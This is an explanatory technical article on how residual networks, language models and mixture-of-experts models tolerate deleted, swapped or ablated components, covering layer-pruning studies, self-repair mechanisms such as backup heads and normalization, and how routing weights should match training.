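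They object that the ensemble reading doesn't explain how a layer can work in so many different subnetworks when its input keeps changing. Refinement offers an explanation. If all the blocks in a stage work on the same features, deleting one gives the next block a less accurate version of the input it expects. Reordering does limited harm for the same reason. But a downsampling block starts a new set of features, so the blocks after it depend on it more.

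In the formal version, a_k is the value of a feature after block k, and A is the value it is approaching. The account requires that

E[a_k − A] = 0

for every block in the stage, so that the estimate is right on average from the start while its errors become smaller. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network. In the first three of its four stages, the average error stayed close to zero, and in each stage the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last stage tended to underestimate.

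The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows the true value of A. Using the stage's final output in place of A makes some of the shrinkage automatic, since a partial sum usually gets closer to the total as terms are added. Images that strongly activate a feature give more direct support. For one feature in the first stage of such a network, three of the nine image patches that activated it most showed light sources and six showed shiny reflections. In later blocks of the same stage, eight of the nine showed reflections, so the blocks had apparently sharpened the feature rather than replaced it.

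A small example shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose a network has to reach 10 from 0, and each of four blocks closes half of the remaining gap. The estimate after each block is 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375. If we delete the second block, the third and fourth have a larger gap to close, and the estimate ends at 8.75. Now suppose the blocks add fixed amounts of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, regardless of their input. The intact network again ends at 9.375, but without the second block it ends at 6.875.

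Reordering the blocks has no effect in either network, and both networks get gradually worse as they lose more blocks. Both accounts therefore fit the mild effect of most single deletions, the smooth decline and the tolerance of reordering. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter has to measure what the surviving blocks contribute, as researchers looking for self-repair in language models have done.

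The accounts are not strictly exclusive, because a network can also compute an average one step at a time. If m_k is the average of the first k estimates x_1 to x_k, then

m_k = m_(k−1) + (x_k − m_(k−1))/k.

A running average can be updated by adding a correction to the old value, which is also the form of a residual block. A network can therefore refine a running estimate and still get its accuracy from averaging.

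### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, also have residual connections around their layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, then compared predictions on a million tokens of text. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original accuracy without retraining, but interfering with the first layer ruined their predictions.

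In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. A swap keeps both computations and changes only their order, so the order can't matter much there. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, which Lad and colleagues suspect is partly because GPT-2's training randomly silenced some units, and partly because its layers are smaller, so each deletion removes fewer weights. They attribute the robustness to ensembling, as Veit and colleagues did for image networks, but the results of their deletions and swaps fit refinement equally well.

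Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed long runs of layers in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They reasoned that a model can lose a run of layers if the signal is similar before and after it, even though the layers are not independent. They measured the angle between the signals entering and leaving each run, deleted the run with the smallest angle, and retrained the model a little to repair the damage.

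Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half of its layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell to the level of guessing. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen family. Each score stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly. But the models' loss after the retraining, which measures how badly they predict ordinary text, rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed. A multiple-choice score may barely change during such a decline, because it changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one. The flat part of the curve is therefore partly masking, as with the spam filter that still flagged obvious spam after losing a sub-network.

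Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined the independence of layers more directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. On ten mathematical word problems, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Layers in the first half influenced later ones considerably, but those in the second half had much less influence on one another, as an ensemble would require.

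But the late layers mattered as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. Independent parts provide redundancy only if, when some are lost, the rest are enough to do the job, and here each late layer seemed to add something useful. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the layers of one Qwen model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, so the deeper model appeared to spread the same computation over more, smaller steps.

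### Does depth work by averaging?

If extra layers mostly make the steps smaller, their benefit should follow a regular pattern. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for it in about 200 published training results from the Chinchilla family of language models. They fitted the formula

loss = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L_0,

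where m is the width of the model, ℓ its number of layers, D the amount of training data and L_0 the loss that no model can avoid. The estimate of α_ℓ was 1.2 ± 0.3. The part of the loss that depends on depth therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and going from 24 layers to 48 would about halve it.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Suppose all ℓ layers attempt the same correction, each with its own independent error. The error of their average then shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss shrinks as 1/ℓ.

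They compared this with the possibility that the layers follow a smooth course in small steps, each building on the last. They trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128 layers. When every layer of the larger network applied the same transformation, its signal followed a smooth course, and the exponent in the smaller networks approached 3 after enough training. When the larger network's layers had unrelated weights, the exponent stayed close to 1, as in the language models. The changes made by neighbouring layers of real language models also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which does not fit a smooth course.

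This is the best quantitative support for the ensemble view, but the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms. They also think layers may form groups that do different jobs, with averaging only inside each group. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", for example, one group of layers seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle and a later group seems to pick out the city.

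The scaling law also compares models trained at different depths, whereas a 50-layer model that loses ten layers was never trained to work with 40. Suppose each of the 50 layers supplies a fiftieth of the total correction. Deleting one leaves the correction 2% short, because the remaining sum isn't rescaled as it would be in an average. Deleting ten leaves it 20% short. If the added loss grows with the square of the shortfall, deleting ten layers adds about a hundred times as much loss as deleting one. Even a network that works entirely by averaging would therefore tolerate losing one layer but not many.

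Measured damage does rise faster than the number of missing layers. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) deleted layers from GPT-2 Medium and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. If these increases simply compounded, deleting all three would raise it by 18%, but it rose by 22.3%. Garcia attributes the difference to each deletion disturbing the input of later layers, which makes further deletions more harmful. That effect and the growing shortfall could both contribute.

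### Swapping, copying and removing

Whether two layers look redundant also depends on the test. Garcia compared two tests that researchers often treat as equivalent. Interchange swaps the positions of two layers, and both still run. Replacement overwrites one layer's weights with the other's, so one computation runs twice and the other not at all. Both tests measure the shift in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical.

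In the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, swapping layers 25 and 26 gave a KL divergence of 0.056, while replacing one with the other gave 0.334, about six times as much. The order of these two layers matters little, but neither is a copy of the other. Among 102 pairs of layers no more than three apart, 18 had a divergence below 0.10 when swapped, and none did when one layer replaced the other. A researcher could therefore find either considerable redundancy or hardly any in the same model, depending on the test.

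Garcia then used each test to decide which layers to delete. The table gives the resulting rise in perplexity.

| Model and test used to choose layers | 1 deleted | 3 deleted | 5 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 116.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, interchange | 9.2% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replacement | 9.2% | 39.1% | 84.7% |

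Interchange was the much better test for Qwen3-8B, while the tests did equally well for Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of layer can matter even more than the table suggests. Although each deletion removes exactly half of the model's paths, deleting layer 17 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting layer 6 raised it by 73.9%.

Garcia gives a reason why the effect of interchanging layers should predict the damage from deleting them. If two layers can trade places, neither depends much on what the other adds, so the model can do without the weaker one. This isn't always true, because the blocks that each close half of a gap can trade places with no effect, yet what each one adds depends on the blocks before it. Garcia does not claim a formal guarantee and relies on the measured deletions.

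The most similar layers are not spare copies like those in triple modular redundancy either. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 4 and 5 were the closest pair under replacement, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%. But when Garcia merged the two by averaging their weights, perplexity rose by 677%. The layers apparently perform similar functions with quite different weights, so averaging the weights preserves neither layer's function. Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks avoids this problem because each network keeps its own weights.

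### Why the first and last layers are exceptions

The first layer of a language model receives signals that represent separate tokens with little or no context. In the Pythia models that Liu and colleagues examined, the first layer rotated the signal's direction by nearly 90 degrees, while a typical middle layer of the 410-million-parameter version rotated it by about 26 degrees. If a middle layer is removed, the next layer still receives a signal that points in roughly the usual direction. Removing the first layer gives every later layer an input very different from its usual one.

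The relative size of a layer's output also matters. The signal grows as layers add to it, so an early layer's output makes up a larger share of the sum. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into numbers. This is especially true of Pythia, where one half of each layer combines information from different tokens while the other half processes each token separately, and the two run in parallel. In the first layer, the half that processes tokens separately therefore receives information only about the current token.

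The last layer turns the signal into a specific prediction, and no later layer can compensate if it is missing. Lad and colleagues found that the final layers make unusually large changes to the signal and contain many neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens. Gromov and colleagues found that runs of layers that included the final one changed the signal most, and they advise never deleting it. But the effect varies between models. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions largely unchanged.

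These layers resemble the downsampling blocks of image networks because they change the kind of information that the signal carries. Neighbouring middle layers can perform similar functions, so if one is lost, others still do similar work. If only one layer performs a function, no other layer provides a similar output to average with its own.

### Tasks that depend on a single layer

Middle layers can also serve such functions, and average performance on ordinary text may not reveal them. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers hurt performance on mathematical word problems, even while MMLU scores held steady. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights. News summarization was mostly stable, but scores in mathematics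 and programming fell sharply when certain layers were missing. These critical layers differed between models and tasks.

Errors might simply accumulate over longer answers. If a missing layer adds a 2% chance of a mistake at each step, a 30-step solution has only a 55% chance of avoiding mistakes altogether. To rule this out, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 short problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer. Llama's accuracy still dropped substantially when it lost certain layers near the middle, so the deletion had damaged arithmetic itself. In programming, removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of unmatched parentheses.

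*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes another way long reasoning can break down: models that had lost layers fell into repetitive loops. On one mathematics problem, a model found the correct candidate early but kept rechecking cases it had already ruled out. Giving such models more time to think no longer improved their results.

Even after retraining on a single task, the surviving layers did not fully make up for the missing ones. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from each model, then retrained all the remaining weights on mathematical word problems that the intact model had solved. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the deletion. Mistral's recovered to 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally.

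## Do the surviving parts of a language model change to make up for a removed part?

Often they do, but they usually make up for only part of the loss, and the amount varies greatly from one input to the next. After researchers remove part of a language model, later parts may add more to the right answer than before, or subtract less from it. The main disagreement is over whether spare parts take over a job they don't normally do, or the later parts follow the same rule as always and respond to a changed input.

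### Measuring self-repair

A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token it could predict next, and a higher score means a higher probability. The scores come from the final sum of all the components' outputs, so a researcher can work out how much each component adds to the correct token's score. This amount is the component's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure repair with the formula

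self-repair = Δscore − ΔDE.

Self-repair is Δscore − ΔDE, where Δscore is the change in the correct token's score after an ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes elsewhere have offset 60% of the loss. If the score fell by 0.7 instead, self-repair would be −0.2, meaning that later parts work worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

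This measurement can distinguish between the two accounts of residual networks, which deletion alone could not do. Blocks that add fixed amounts show no self-repair. In the earlier example, however, four blocks each closed half of the remaining gap to 10, and the second block added 2.5. Deleting it lowered the result by only 0.625, because the third block's contribution rose from 1.25 to 2.5 and the fourth's from 0.625 to 1.25. The self-repair is therefore 1.875, or 75% of the deleted block's contribution.

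The formula measures only a component's direct contribution to the score. A head can also contribute indirectly by supplying information to later heads, and a high self-repair figure doesn't show whether anything replaces that information.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first noticed this compensation while studying how a model completes one kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if a sentence first says that Mary and John went shopping and then breaks off just before naming the person John handed a drink to, the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 heads.

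Three of these heads, the name movers, pick out "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they pick out. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

When the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads began to copy the name. The researchers called these heads backup name movers because they did not normally play that role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured this compensation. Removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

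The backups were therefore already somewhat active in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda also found that some of them copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. The word "backup" describes what these heads do in one kind of sentence, and they may do other things in other text.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly silences units during training, had caused GPT-2 to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout or any method that skips layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

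For each prompt, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the model's top-rated token. They then applied resample ablation to one attention layer (all its heads together) and recorded the direct effects again. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

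They found a second response in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the half of each layer that processes each token separately. Late MLPs often lowered the score of the leading token, and they lowered it less once an attention layer that supported the token was removed. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score when the removed layer was in the middle of the model.

Attention layers did more of the repair after early ablations, while MLPs did almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32. The response at that layer was also nearly proportional to the removed layer's direct effect, which accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers changed. When a very late layer is removed, few layers remain after it to respond.

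These results show that dropout is not necessary for the effect, though it could still strengthen the effect in models that use it. Why the effect arises is still unclear, because a model in normal use never loses a layer and would seem to gain nothing from repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break a component, so that models that can cope with the loss learn better, but they did not test this.

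### Repair on ordinary text

Both studies used a narrow set of prompts, so the effect might have been specific to those tasks. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families on general text, using a million tokens for the smaller models. Because most heads matter for only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in all these models.

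The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later parts offset almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect hardly predicted how much the score would fall. Some common types of head seemed to get no repair, including induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before.

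Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. They identified two mechanisms, neither of which requires a backup part to take over for the removed one.

### Rescaling the final sum

Before a model calculates its scores, it normalizes the final sum by dividing it by a factor, S, that is proportional to the sum's size. Components often push the sum in similar directions, so removing one tends to shrink it. The new factor, S′, is then smaller than S, so the remaining components have more effect on the scores.

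For a head with no other component after it, the change in the correct token's score is

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the score is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The score drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19, even though no surviving component's output has changed.

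Rescaling can recover some of the score that the correct token loses when a head is removed, but it can't change which token scores highest, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. Suppose removing the head leaves the correct token at 9.5 before rescaling, and a rival token that the head doesn't affect at 9.8. Multiplying both by 1.02 raises them to 9.69 and 9.996, so the rival still scores higher.

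Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect. They raised negative results to 0%, lowered those above 100% to 100%, and averaged them all. The 30% is therefore a share of the direct effect, not of the total repair. They note that it could also mean normalization more than offsets the head's direct effect in about 30% of cases, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

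The ablation method also affects the measured repair. Removing one head in Pythia-160M shrank the scaling factor on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation may therefore cause some of the repair that the experiment records.

### Anti-erasure

The other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, explains the behavior of the late MLPs in the Hydra experiments. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, which is called erasure. The net gain is 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. The head's direct effect was 1.0, so the self-repair is 0.7.

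On most tokens, the neuron in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct token's score before the ablation, and it lowered that score less afterwards.

A few neurons can provide much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, but the neuron differed between prompts. When the researchers ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also changed slightly in both directions, and many of these changes cancelled out.

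Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, calculated how much each mechanism contributes on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They first identified copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that the model is about to predict; GPT-2 Small's negative name movers are of this type. The fall H in the right name's lead is then

H = D − R − B − N,

where D is the direct effect of the removed heads, R the amount by which copy suppression weakens, B the net change in all other components and N the effect of normalization. When they removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components and the remaining 0.14 from normalization. Lifting a brake therefore explained about a third of the repair, and more than half came from components that could include genuine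 backups.

### A fixed response instead of a takeover

Ahmad and colleagues argue that even these backups do nothing new. They say a later unit's contribution depends on the signal from an earlier one through a coefficient that the ablation doesn't change. If the coefficient is negative, the later unit already counteracts that signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this counteracting effect, so the later unit's measured contribution increases.

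The blocks that each close half of a gap add 5 − y/2 to the sum y they receive. When an earlier block is removed, y is smaller, so each later block adds more, even though its rule has not changed. Rushing and Nanda found a similar response in an attention head in GPT-2 Medium. The more copies of the head's own output they added to its input, the less the head contributed.

An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish a takeover from a fixed response, because it compares only two states. A unit that switches on when the signal disappears (a takeover) and one whose contribution rises in proportion to the loss of signal (a fixed response) could both contribute 0 before the ablation and 0.4 afterwards. An experimenter has to weaken the signal in steps to tell them apart.

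Ahmad and colleagues used a task in which a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one asserted fact. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with seven to nine billion weights. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the strength of the verdict.

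They then set each core neuron to a chosen dose, λ. If the neuron outputs a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint of the two, a dose of λ means an output of

m − (λ/2)(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the partner statement. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where its output does not push towards either verdict. Every ablation that fixes the neuron's output corresponds to some dose, but the experimenter does not choose that dose, and it differs between pairs. Suppose a neuron's average output over all statements is 4. The table gives the dose for two invented pairs.

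| Ablation | Outputs of 6 and 2 | Outputs of 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Mean (4) | 0 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | −9 |

Mean ablation neutralizes the signal in the first pair and reverses it in the second. In both pairs, zero ablation changes the signal by far more than a reversal would. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses as far from zero as 5.1. Ablations that look identical can disturb the signal by very different amounts, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

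### How well the line fits

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit, r, contributed to the right verdict. They did so by giving the unit the value it has on the partner statement and recording how far the model's preference for the right verdict dropped. According to their law, this contribution is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

The constant own_r is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ_r is the fixed coefficient. A unit with a negative γ_r is a counterweight, and removing the core's signal raises its contribution. A unit with a positive γ_r is a relay, which passes the core's signal on, so its contribution falls with the core's and adds to the damage.

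One counterweight neuron in Mistral has an own_r of about −0.39 and a γ_r of about −0.40. It contributes −0.79 in the intact model, which works against the right answer. Its contribution is −0.39 when the core is neutral and about zero when the core's signal is reversed. If an ablation happened to neutralize the core, the neuron's contribution would rise by 0.40. A researcher might count that rise as compensation, even though the neuron would still work against the right answer.

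The researchers tested 81 later units and found a coefficient clearly different from zero in 68 of them. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers picked units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

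They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the results at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these doses, depending on the model. This shows that the responses are fairly smooth, but not that they are linear. A gentle curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, but the curvature was small and allowing for it barely changed the coefficients.

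Averaging could also hide abrupt switches. Each point is an average over about 500 pairs of statements, so if a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, its average contribution could still rise smoothly.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law beyond true-or-false questions, using the name task in GPT-2 Small. They varied the signal from two of the name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that Wang and colleagues had classed as backups. One of the two negative name movers had the largest coefficient in magnitude, −0.89, about seven times that of the next head.

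Of the three remaining heads, the two backups hardly responded, and the second negative name mover had a curved response. Holding the first negative name mover fixed along with the core made the curve nearly straight, which suggests that the second had been responding to the first.

The evidence covers only two simple tasks, each with an answer at a single position. The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, beyond which most responses level off. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out true switching elsewhere, in which a unit that does not respond to the core anywhere in its normal range becomes active only after an ablation. Their law would not describe such a takeover.

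### The disagreement over normalization

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the increase in the units they examined, far below the 30% from 2024. That maximum came at an extreme dose of −7, and at a dose of −1 the largest share was 0.6%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments disturbed the models in different ways. Deleting a component usually shrinks the final sum. Replacing its value with one from the opposite statement need not shrink the sum, because the new value is similar in size. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters when researchers delete components, and say their result does not apply to that case.

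Two later deletion experiments on the name task gave intermediate results. Gupta and colleagues attributed about 14% of the repair in GPT-2 XL to normalization. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors fixed in GPT-2 Small, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. These percentages measure different things, but both suggest that normalization plays a real but fairly small part in the repair after a deletion.

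### Finding backups by removing two things

Backups are hard to find because they may look unimportant in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model cannot always distinguish an idle backup from a useless part. Their method, conditional co-ablation, first removes a known set of components and then tests whether other components have become more important. The score for a component u, given a removed set 𝒮, is

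(effect of removing u after 𝒮 is gone) − (effect of removing u alone),

where "effect" means the size of the shift in the model's output. Suppose that removing a head alone has an effect of 0.1, and removing it after the name movers are gone has an effect of 0.9. Its score is 0.8. A head with an effect of 0.9 in both cases is important but scores 0, because its role has not changed.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backups among 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage to the output, the method's score fell to about 40%, no better than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage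 in general.

To test whether the change in these heads causes the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. The right name's lead dropped by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, with large variation between runs. The lead therefore survives partly because the top-ranked heads change their outputs.

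The evidence that the method works for other behaviours is weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

These results are compatible with a fixed coefficient. If own_r is 0.4 and γ_r is −0.4, a unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.4 when the signal is neutral. It looks like a dormant backup that switches on, and conditional co-ablation would give it a high score, but it follows the same linear rule throughout. The backups in GPT-2 Small also responded more strongly as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, as a graded rule would predict.

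Conditional co-ablation is suited to finding parts that become more important after an ablation, so it can miss other kinds of repair, such as anti-erasure, which comes from parts that become less important. A unit like the neuron in Mistral, whose effect goes from −0.79 to −0.39, would tend to get a negative score because its effect shrinks, even though that change helps.

### What "compensate" can still mean

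If the linear account is right, language models still repair themselves in the sense used here, because the intact parts' contributions change in ways that offset some of the loss. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a passive release, but it is not passive redundancy. They reject the stronger claim that some parts are held in reserve and take on a new function when another part fails.

The distinction matters in practice because a fixed response can be measured before anything breaks. In all four models, Ahmad and colleagues could roughly rank the coefficients by strength from the weights alone, by comparing the direction the core neuron writes in with the direction each later unit responds to. The rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.82. However, they could not determine the sign of a coefficient from the weights, so they could not tell whether a unit would offset a loss or make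 it worse.

A fixed response also works only over a limited range. An ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an ordinary value, whereas a flipped exponent bit can make that output enormous. Such a fault is far outside the range where the law holds, and because the response of the compensating components levels off, they could offset only a tiny part of it. Self-repair after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model would survive hardware faults of this kind.

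### Less repair in larger models

If much of the repair comes from released opposition, a model with less opposition should repair itself less. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in six Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion weights. They removed enough name-copying heads from each model to directly reduce the right name's lead by 0.5. The smallest model made up about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest made up only about 0.12, so the lead still fell by about 0.38.

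Copy suppression in the intact models differed in the same direction, lowering the right name's lead by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot in their middle layers and correct this later, while larger ones reach the answer more directly. In the four smaller models, the lead did peak before the last layer and then fall, but this is only a correlation.

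To find out which changes mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with a direct loss of about 0.8 and held some of the surviving heads at their original outputs. The table shows how far the lead fell; a negative number means it rose.

| Pythia model | Direct loss | All heads free to change | Backups held fixed | Backups and copy suppression held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
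| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, most of the repair disappeared only when copy suppression could not weaken. In the 12-billion-weight model, the backups still prevented a loss of about 0.30, although the net change across all surviving attention heads was only 0.07. Larger models therefore still have protective responses, but harmful changes in other heads may cancel much of the benefit, an explanation that Gupta and colleagues have not tested.

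Self-repair also occurs when components are damaged but still running. In the smallest model, the researchers used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten name-copying heads to four bits. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54. With a more careful method and milder damage, 55% of the direct loss reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, though the share did not rise steadily with model size.

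These experiments cover one task and models that are small by current standards, with one trained network of each size. A second family, OPT, showed the same general trend under rounding. A small model's tolerance of damage is thus a poor guide to that of a larger model of the same design.

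## What happens when a mixture-of-experts model loses experts?

A large mixture-of-experts model can lose a few percent of its experts with little effect on its scores if its router stops sending tokens to them. The effect of larger losses depends on which experts are lost and how the layer combines the outputs of the rest. Some models also have a handful of experts whose loss ruins the model's performance.

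### Routing one token

A typical router converts its scores for the N experts in a layer, z_1 to z_N, into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and picks the k experts with the highest ones. If h is the signal on the residual connection, the layer passes on

h + Σ g_i y_i,

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, y_i is the output of expert i and g_i its weight. Some models, such as OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2, use the probabilities themselves as weights, so the chosen experts' weights add up to less than one. Others, such as Qwen3 and Granite, divide by the total so that the weights add up to exactly one.

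The router's scores depend only on the token, so it keeps selecting a broken expert until the operator marks it as missing. The layer can then leave the slot empty, rescale the remaining weights, or promote the next-ranked expert. Suppose the router selects the top two of four experts, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and expert 1 fails. Leaving the slot empty keeps expert 2 at its original weight, rescaling increases that weight, and promotion adds expert 3.

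| Response | Weights if the model uses raw probabilities | Weights if the model normalizes |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | expert 1: 0.40, expert 2: 0.30 | expert 1: 0.57, expert 2: 0.43 |
| Slot left empty | expert 2: 0.30 | expert 2: 0.43 |
| Survivor rescaled to 1 | expert 2: 1.00 | expert 2: 1.00 |
| Expert 3 promoted | expert 2: 0.30, expert 3: 0.20 | expert 2: 0.60, expert 3: 0.40 |

If the failed expert's slot is left empty, expert 2's contribution doesn't change, so any tolerance within the layer is passive redundancy. Rescaling and promotion do change what the intact experts contribute, and they count as self-repair if the change offsets part of the loss. Expert 3 was idle for this token before the fault, unlike the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which were already somewhat active.

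### Matching the weights to the training

Choosing the wrong weights for the surviving experts can do far more damage than losing the other experts. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, disabled the least active half of the experts in every layer and compared four responses to the loss, with the same surviving experts each time. The table gives the perplexity for each response (higher is worse). "Recalculated" means that the router calculated the weights as if the missing experts had never existed.

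| Model | Intact | Slots left empty | Survivors rescaled to 1 | Promotion, recalculated weights | Promotion, raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 10,302 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

Rescaling ruins the first two models, which use raw probabilities, because it makes the experts' output too large relative to the residual signal. In the example above, rescaling more than triples the weight of expert 2. The last two models normalize the probabilities, so using raw ones makes the experts' output too small. In each model, the worst way to handle lost experts was the one that departed from the weighting rule used in training.

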